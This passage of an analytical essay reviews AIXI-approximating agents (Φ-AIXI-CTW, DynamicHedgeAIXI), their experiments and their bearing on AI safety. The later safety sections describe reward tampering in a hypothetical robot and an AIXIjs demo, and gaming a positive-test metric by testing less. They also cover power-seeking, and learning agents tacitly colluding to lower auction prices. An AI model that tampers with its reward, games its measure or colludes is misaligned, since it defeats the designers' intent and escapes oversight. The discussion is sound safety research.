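Yang-Zhao and colleagues also replaced RF-BDD with an ordinary random forest, a standard way to rank features by how well they predict an outcome, and used its top thirty predicates. The agent's average reward then fell during training, under both the weak and the strong vaccine. They think this happened because the top thirty included every predicate about the trend in the reward but none about changes in the infection rate, which help predict the epidemic's course. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by swapping only those predicates.

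With the strong vaccine and a high penalty for infections, the agent kept vaccinating long after it had stopped helping. Immunity lasts for the whole episode and rises only twice, so at most ten vaccinations can be useful, two for each fifth of the population. Every later one incurs a penalty of 113 with no benefit. The selected predicates mostly describe current infection rates, so if vaccinating has a high estimated value in a common state, the agent vaccinates whenever that state comes up, however often it has done so before. Yang-Zhao and colleagues concede that even the full set of 1,489 predicates lacks the information needed to tell when further vaccination is useless. They expect better domain knowledge to solve the problem. Ten more predicates might be enough, recording for each fifth of the population whether it has had one dose in the episode and whether it has had two.

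### Adding models to a running agent

Φ-AIXI-CTW cannot add such predicates once it has made its selection. *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* calls the fixed class of models an "irreducible source of error". If every model in the class is wrong about something that keeps recurring, more data only helps the agent find the best of its wrong models. In Jackpot, an agent with no predicate for multiples of 7 would learn the average result of a bet more and more accurately but would never learn when to bet.

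DynamicHedgeAIXI lets a human operator supply new predicates while the agent runs. Each new set of predicates becomes a Φ-BCTW model, which joins the agent's existing models. To choose an action, the agent runs a separate tree search with each model to estimate the future reward of every option, then takes the option with the highest weighted average. Each search is run as if its own model were right, so the estimates don't include the value of finding out which model is right. The agent relies on random moves for exploration.

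The weights come from a variant of Hedge, a standard algorithm for combining forecasts. On each step, a model's loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the reward that actually came. Model $i$'s weight is proportional to $e^{-\eta L_i}$, where $L_i$ is its total loss so far and $\eta$ is the learning rate. When $\eta=1$, $e^{-\eta L_i}$ is the product of the probabilities the model gave to the actual rewards. Ng explains in *Approximating Solomonoff Induction* (2024) that Hedge is then an exact Bayesian mixture and the weights are posterior probabilities.

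A new model has no past losses from which to set its first weight, so the agent uses a method from GrowingHedge, an algorithm in Mourtada and Maillard's *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017). It treats the new model as if its predictions had matched the mixture's until it was added. The model's starting weight is therefore $e^{-L}$, where $L$ is the mixture's total loss up to that point. DynamicHedge, the version in Yang-Zhao's agent, also allows models to be removed. Each model is active for one unbroken period and is then permanently removed, which limits the amount of computation.

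Suppose two models start with equal weight and build up losses of 9 and 14. Their weights are $e^{-9}$ and $e^{-14}$, so the better model has 99.3% of the total and the worse one 0.7%. The mixture's loss is

$$L=-\ln\frac{e^{-9}+e^{-14}}{2}\approx 9.69$$

Now a new model replaces the worse one. Its weight is $e^{-9.69}$ against $e^{-9}$ for the remaining model, which gives it about 33% of the total. If it had inherited the old model's weight, it would have 0.7%. The higher starting weight lets the agent respond faster. If the new model's loss is lower than the remaining model's by 0.1 on every step, their weights become equal after 7 steps, compared with 50 from the inherited weight. The delay can be much longer if the old model has been in use for a long time. A model that is worse by 0.01 per step falls 40 behind in total loss over 4,000 steps, and a replacement that inherits its weight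 and is better by 0.01 per step would need another 4,000 steps to catch up.

A newcomer's share gets smaller as more models pass through the agent. If the models it drops have negligible weight, the newcomer starts with one part in $N$, where $N$ is the number of models seen so far, itself included. An agent that began with ten models would give the first newcomer a share of 1/11 and the tenth a share of 1/20. The price of this caution is about $\ln N$ in loss for each switch to a new model, and the same logarithm appears in the paper's main guarantee:

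$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(V_\xi(h_{<t})-V_{\mu_t}(h_{<t})\big)^2\Big]\;\le\;4kH^3r_{\max}^2\log|\bar M_T|$$

Here $V_\xi$ is the expected future reward under the mixture after the history $h_{<t}$, and $V_{\mu_t}$ is the expected future reward under $\mu_t$, the correct model at time $t$. $H$ is the horizon, $r_{\max}$ the largest reward, $k$ the number of times the correct model changes, and $|\bar M_T|$ the number of models seen up to time $T$. The total error grows with the number of changes times the logarithm of the number of models. If that product grows more slowly than time, the average error shrinks to zero. With a horizon of 10, 30 models seen and a change every 4,000 steps, the typical gap is at most about $1.8\,r_{\max}$, while the total reward over the horizon can be $10\,r_{\max}$.

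The guarantee covers fewer situations than those that motivate the agent. It averages over histories generated by the sequence of correct models, so it assumes that one of the agent's current models is exactly right at every moment. It also assumes that the correct model changes only to one that has just arrived, so it does not cover an environment that returns to an earlier pattern. Mourtada and Maillard give a related algorithm that handles such returns, with an added penalty for each one.

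Even if no model is right, Hedge ensures that the mixture's total prediction loss is not much worse than that of the best available model, but it gives no such guarantee about the value of actions. According to Ng's note, the learning rate should decrease over time when the truth may lie outside the model class, to avoid pathological behaviour. DynamicHedgeAIXI keeps the rate at 1, even though it was built because the right model may be missing.

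The way the agent scores its models may also have a loophole. The agent weights models only by how well they predict rewards, so a model can't gain weight by predicting irrelevant details. But in the published algorithm, a model predicts the reward from the new state, which the agent computes from a history that already includes that reward. A model with a predicate that reads the latest reward could therefore score very well without helping the agent plan.

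### Learning from a simulated expert

The later experiments used rock-paper-scissors, Taxi and the epidemic, with five random seeds for each. In place of a human participant, the researchers prepared a set of useful predicates and a set of poor ones. The poor ones included random bits and useful predicates with randomly corrupted answers. Every 4,000 steps, the agent dropped its lowest-weighted model and received a new one, already trained on the preceding 4,000 steps. The share of useful predicates in a new model was 5% at first and rose by 5 percentage points with each new model. The agent had at most ten models at once.

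The most informative comparison was with HedgeAIXI, which is the same as DynamicHedgeAIXI except that a new model starts with the weight of the model it replaces, so any difference between the two agents comes from the starting weights. On Taxi and the epidemic task, both agents made little progress until they received useful models. DynamicHedgeAIXI then improved faster, most clearly on Taxi, as the worked example would suggest. Both agents did far better than U-Tree and PARSS-DT, which could split only on the poor predicates and the useful ones released so far.

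On rock-paper-scissors, U-Tree was steadier than DynamicHedgeAIXI. The game needs only two predicates, and U-Tree quickly found the right splits and stopped searching. DynamicHedgeAIXI was unstable at first but eventually played optimally. The paper attributes the instability to the agent repeatedly moving weight to new models. The schedule may also have contributed, since frequently adding models hurts performance when most of them are bad. Each model for this game had only two predicates, and the number of useful ones was the scheduled share of two, rounded down. No new model therefore had a useful predicate until the share reached 50%, after 36,000 steps, and none had two until 76,000.

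For one run of the epidemic, the paper also plots the weights between steps 40,000 and 60,000. The leading model's weight dropped sharply whenever a new model was added. The weights then settled quickly on the best predictor, which twice in this period was a new model. This is good evidence that the weighting works as intended. It is weaker evidence of how well the epidemic was controlled at that stage, because with the exploration settings in the paper's appendix, about 94% of the agent's moves would still be random at step 60,000.

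### Missing comparisons

Neither paper tests MC-AIXI-CTW, the agent both aim to improve on. This is understandable for the epidemic problem, where one full set of test results takes at least 1,796 bits and MC-AIXI-CTW never used a context of more than 96 bits. But MC-AIXI-CTW could have played Jackpot and Taxi, and it had already reached the best possible score on rock-paper-scissors in 2011. The papers also omit any ΦMDP agent, although Φ-AIXI-CTW takes its selection criterion from that line of work. The later paper doesn't test Φ-AIXI-CTW either, so it doesn't measure how much an agent gains from receiving predicates gradually compared with choosing from all of them at the start.

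Deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks to choose actions, is missing from the comparison too. Yang-Zhao and colleagues say that researchers model epidemics so differently that their results are hard to compare. That is a fair reason not to compare published scores, but it does not rule out running a standard deep-learning agent on their own task. In *Privacy Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Population Processes*, Yang-Zhao and Ng (2024) later used such an agent, DQN, to control epidemics on networks of 82,168 to 1,134,890 people. They wanted to measure how much performance suffers when noise in the data protects individuals' privacy. That agent saw only the share of people in each condition and could only choose how many to quarantine, so its results cannot replace the missing comparison.

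All the comparisons also depend on useful predicates that people wrote. Giving the rival methods the same predicates makes the comparisons fair, but it doesn't show how well an agent would perform without them. *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* acknowledges the "transfer of a huge burden of learning to the human expert" as a key limitation. In the experiments, the simulated expert improved on a fixed schedule, which a real expert might not do.

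As a remedy, the paper proposes generating predicates partly automatically and running RF-BDD on small batches of them as the agent runs. This would reduce the work of choosing predicates, but RF-BDD can select only from predicates that a person or program has already generated, and in the vaccination example the necessary one was missing. The paper also suggests statistical predicate invention, in which a program creates new predicates from data. This addresses the problem of missing predicates more directly, but the paper leaves it to future work.

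## What do these agents show about universal agents and AI safety?

Safety researchers often use AIXI as a model of AI systems far more capable than today's. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes a continuum of machine intelligence that ends in "Universal AI", the theory built around AIXI, and calls that endpoint theoretically well understood. Nobody can experiment on AIXI itself, so the question is how much the working approximations reveal about it.

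Yang-Zhao's agents show that AIXI is a usable guide to design. An agent that averages over many models and plans with the average can learn simple games and contain a simulated epidemic. The agents do not test AIXI's universality, because the convergence theorem is useful for them only if a tree built from their own predicates predicts well.

A poor result is just as hard to trace back to AIXI, because the fault may lie in the approximation's planner. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) presents browser demonstrations of AIXI-like agents in small grid mazes. Even an agent with a perfect model of its maze scored below the optimum, because its ρUCT planner wasted simulations on plans such as going left, right and left again.

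### How much depends on the prior

AIXI favors short programs, and which programs are short depends on the choice of universal Turing machine. For pure prediction, changing the machine changes the error bounds only by a constant. For AIXI, however, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that an unlucky or malicious choice makes the agent "misbehave drastically". They also proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in some. Pareto optimality therefore cannot distinguish AIXI from an agent that acts at random.

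Aslanides reproduced one such failure. The agent starts in the corner of a maze that has no traps, but it assigns a very high probability to traps in the adjacent squares. It would lose 5 points per step forever in a trap and loses only 1 per step by waiting, so it waits for the whole simulation. If it put the chance of a trap at 99%, moving would be worthwhile only if it earned at least 396 more points per step in a safe maze than by waiting. More time does not help, because the agent never takes the step that would prove it wrong. Yang-Zhao's agents can escape this kind of error because they sometimes move at random, but random moves are not part of AIXI's definition and would be dangerous in a world with real traps.

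The designers of Yang-Zhao's agents choose predicates that determine which environments count as simple, much as the choice of universal machine does in AIXI. The order of the predicates also matters, because Φ-BCTW tests them in a fixed sequence from the root of the tree. With ten predicates, the tree that uses only the first has a prior of 1/8. A tree in which every prediction depends on the tenth must split everywhere above it, so its prior is $2^{-1023}$. The prior contributes about 2 to the convergence theorem's error bound for the first tree and about 709 for the second. Enough data can overcome a bad order, but the agents' success is still partly evidence about their designers' choices.

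Other universal agents do not plan as AIXI does. Self-AIXI (Catt and colleagues, 2023) learns to predict its own behaviour as well as the environment's, and takes the action with the highest predicted value. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) removes the environment model too. Its agent, AIQI, predicts directly from its history how much reward will follow each action. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can eventually come as close to optimal as its designers like, provided that its predictors include the true one for its own behaviour. AIXI has no such guarantee, because it may explore too little. The same method repairs Self-AIXI's optimality proof, which had relied on unjustified assumptions. A version of AIQI built on context tree weighting did better than MC-AIXI-CTW in the same computing time on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid, although MC-AIXI-CTW can play optimally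 with far more computation. Safety arguments that rely on AIXI's explicit model of the world may therefore not apply to every universal agent.

### Taking control of the reward

One safety argument applies to reward maximisers however they plan. Such an agent has a reason to seize control of its reward signal, which researchers call wireheading or reward tampering. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that an agent can never learn from observation that its designers meant something other than the signal. Suppose a cleaning robot gets a reward whenever a camera shows a tidy room. The reward might depend on the tidiness or on the camera image, and every ordinary day fits both hypotheses. The robot can test them by holding a photograph of a tidy room in front of the camera, and it then gets the reward.

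AIXI's mixture contains both hypotheses, since both are computable. A small approximation may have no model in which its actions affect the camera, so it may leave the camera alone out of ignorance. Good behaviour in such an agent is therefore weak evidence that a more capable agent would also behave well.

In one AIXIjs demonstration of tampering, Aslanides placed a tile in the maze that lets the agent alter its own sensors, so that every later percept carries a reward of about $10^{16}$. The agent first searches for the ordinary source of reward. Once the tile comes within its planning horizon of six steps, it goes straight there and does nothing useful afterwards. Until then, only its short horizon kept it working as intended. The agent evidently had the tile in its models already, so the demonstration shows that it prefers tampering but doesn't test whether it could discover tampering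 for itself. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) extended this work with a taxonomy of wireheading and experiments on variants of AIXI that are partly inside their environments.

In the epidemic task, which Yang-Zhao and colleagues did not design as a safety test, the agent loses reward for positive tests rather than for infections. A real health authority could reduce positive tests by testing fewer people, but the agent could only vaccinate, quarantine or do nothing. Its good behaviour is therefore no evidence that it would have refrained from gaming the measure if it had been able to.

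Suppose the agent had one more action, which halved testing and carried no penalty of its own. With 100 infectious people and the 2023 test settings, about 72 would test positive, for a penalty of about 720 at 10 per positive test. Halving the tests would reduce that penalty by about 360 without preventing any infections, while vaccinating a fifth of the population incurs a penalty of about 113. The agent would only have to find that the action raises its reward to learn to use it, and would need no concept of cheating.

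One response is to give the agent a goal other than reward. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend AIXI to a wide class of utility functions, which assign a value to the agent's whole history. They prove that an optimal policy exists whenever the utility function is continuous. They were motivated partly by the argument that AIXI would seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards the creators chose.

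Extending AIXI to other goals requires designers to choose a value for histories that break off. Some hypotheses in the mixture predict only a finite history, which some researchers interpret as a chance that the agent dies. Ordinary AIXI counts everything after that point as zero. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, a safe action gives a reward of 1, and a risky one gives 2 but half the time ends the interaction before giving any reward. Under that rule, if rewards count for 1/2 on the first step, 1/4 on the second and so on, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. Wyeth and Hutter also explore treating the break as ignorance about what comes next, instead of death.

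A new utility function does not prevent tampering, because it still depends on what the agent perceives. A robot that values the sight of a tidy room can still use the photograph. Aslanides similarly writes on the *AIXIjs* website that agents with their own utility functions can in principle care about the real state of the world, but only if they do not delude themselves.

### An agent outside its world

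Another argument, made by Demski and Garrabrant (2019) in *Embedded Agency*, is that AIXI is "dualistic", meaning that it exists outside its environment and interacts with it only through fixed channels. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not live in the game. This separation follows from the mathematics, because AIXI's models are computable and AIXI is not, so none of them can contain an exact copy of it.

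Critics worry that a physical AIXI would damage its own hardware, since it assumes that nothing in the world can change how it chooses. Minor damage would lower its reward, so it could learn to avoid such damage without understanding the cause. This only partly answers the worry, because the agent couldn't learn from its first serious mistake if that mistake were fatal.

An obvious repair is to use a single universal mixture to predict both the agent's actions and its percepts. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this would fail. Wyeth and Hutter analysed the resulting agent, Joint AIXI, and found a failure in a trivial environment where the agent sends a 0 or a 1 and gets the same bit back. For some sequences of actions, the probability that Joint AIXI's mixture assigns to every reply being correct falls to zero, while under AIXI's own mixture it never falls below a fixed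 positive level. The proof has an adversary choose the actions, and no computer program could generate them. Nobody knows whether Joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself.

The mixture's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1 because some programs stop printing. A small correction, rescaling them to add up to 1, lets the agent learn to predict every deterministic computable environment, whatever actions it takes. Whether this also holds for environments that involve chance is an open question. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses Joint AIXI to illustrate the failures of this approach, not as a proposed solution.

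Wyeth and Hutter see more promise in reflective AIXI. Its models can consult a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that use the oracle. This puts the agent inside its own model class, so it can reason about agents like itself. An algorithm can approximate the oracle ever more closely, which suggests a new way to build working agents. But reflective AIXI still assumes unlimited computation, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know how it would treat improvements to itself.

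Yang-Zhao's agents are computable, but like AIXI, they are separate from the world they model. Their trees take actions as inputs without predicting them, and no tree describes the program that builds and searches the trees. Nothing in Jackpot, Taxi or the epidemic can damage that program, so the experiments do not show how the agents would act if something could.

### Charging agents for the harm they do

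Yang-Zhao's own work on safety is about the harm that agents do to others. In *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025) propose making each agent pay for the harm it does. Ng announced the paper's first version, from 2024, in the blog post *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent Universal Reinforcement Learning*. Speaking only for himself, he said he was a "late convert" who had not taken the safety of artificial general intelligence seriously until about a year before.

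The charge comes from a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, a standard tool from the theory of auctions. On each step, every agent reports how much it values each possible joint action. The mechanism carries out the action $a^*$ with the highest total value and charges agent $i$

$$p_i=\max_a\sum_{j\neq i}v_j(a)-\sum_{j\neq i}v_j(a^*)$$

where $v_j(a)$ is the value that agent $j$ reports for action $a$. The first term is the most that the other agents could have had between them if agent $i$'s wishes did not count. The second is what they get from the chosen action. The difference is the harm that agent $i$'s wishes do to them.

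Suppose a paperclip maker values turning a field into a factory at 10, and two neighbours value keeping the field at 4 and 3. The factory wins by 10 to 7, and the maker pays 7, for a gain of 3. Lying does not help the maker. If it reported 5, it would lose the factory. If it valued the factory at only 6 but reported 10, it would pay 7 for something worth 6.

Ng and colleagues apply this to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. They expect production to stop because each further paperclip brings the maker less reward, and the others value stopping production more as it begins to threaten them. In the example, the maker's value for the next field might fall to 6 while the neighbours' values rise to 5 and 4. The neighbours' combined value of 9 would then exceed the maker's 6, and production would stop.

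In this case, the payment rule awkwardly charges the maker nothing and the neighbours 2 and 1, because each neighbour's report changed the outcome. If there were many neighbours and none of them changed the outcome alone, nobody would pay. Ng and colleagues notice a similar problem in a simple sale, where an owner must pay to keep its own property, and they give remedies that require a subsidy. The problem matters more in the paperclip case, because people might have to buy their safety from an agent much richer than they are.

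Ng and colleagues concede that their argument depends on several conditions. Something else must prevent reward tampering, or the maker could go on receiving false rewards. The agents must also be on roughly equal terms, because if one superintelligent agent's welfare dominates everyone else's, production stops only when that agent wants it to. They also see no fundamental way to enforce the mechanism on powerful agents outside purpose-built platforms. They present the mechanism as a complement to other safety measures, and under these conditions the case is reasonable. But it does not cover the most feared version of the paperclip maximiser, a single dominant agent that nobody can make pay.

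The mechanism also needs agents that can foresee harm. In one of the paper's examples, a treasure lies 100 steps down a tunnel, and an agent that looks only 50 steps ahead values entering at zero. An agent with the same horizon would not object to a disaster 100 steps away. The proof that honesty is in an agent's interest also assumes that the other agents are honest and that every agent fully knows the environment. Ng and colleagues warn that honesty may be harder to ensure when agents have to learn their values from experience.

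An experiment in the paper shows how learning can undermine the prices. Two simulated oil refineries bid for 15,000 pollution permits a day, sold in five batches. When each bid exactly what a batch was worth to it, they paid $11.2 million in total, or about $750 per permit. Q-learning agents that were each rewarded for their own profit brought the average price down to $100. When the researchers rewarded both agents for their joint profit, the price fell to zero, although the agents never communicated explicitly. The fixed number of permits still limited the pollution. In the paperclip argument, production has no such cap, so the amount produced depends only on the reported values.

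The 2025 revision of the paper adapts DynamicHedgeAIXI to this setting, but the paper does not test any approximation of AIXI there. The agent would predict payments as well as rewards, and submit its estimated values to the mechanism instead of choosing an action itself. Ng and colleagues hope that a group of these agents would reach an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain much by changing its strategy alone. The theorem they rely on requires a "grain of truth", which means that each agent must give some probability to the strategies the others actually use. AIXI agents cannot do this for one another, for the same reason that AIXI cannot model itself.

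Ng and colleagues think DynamicHedgeAIXI has "a realistic chance" of meeting the condition, because it can receive new models as it runs and its logic can express any computable strategy, but they do not prove that it will. The agent's mixture must actually contain a model of the strategy, and a model of another DynamicHedgeAIXI agent would have to capture that agent's own models and tree searches, including its model of the first agent. Where the condition fails, they suggest other learning methods that lead to a weaker form of equilibrium. Neither kind of equilibrium is necessarily safe. Overfishing, for example, can be an equilibrium because no single boat gains by holding back. The VCG charges are meant to prevent such outcomes.
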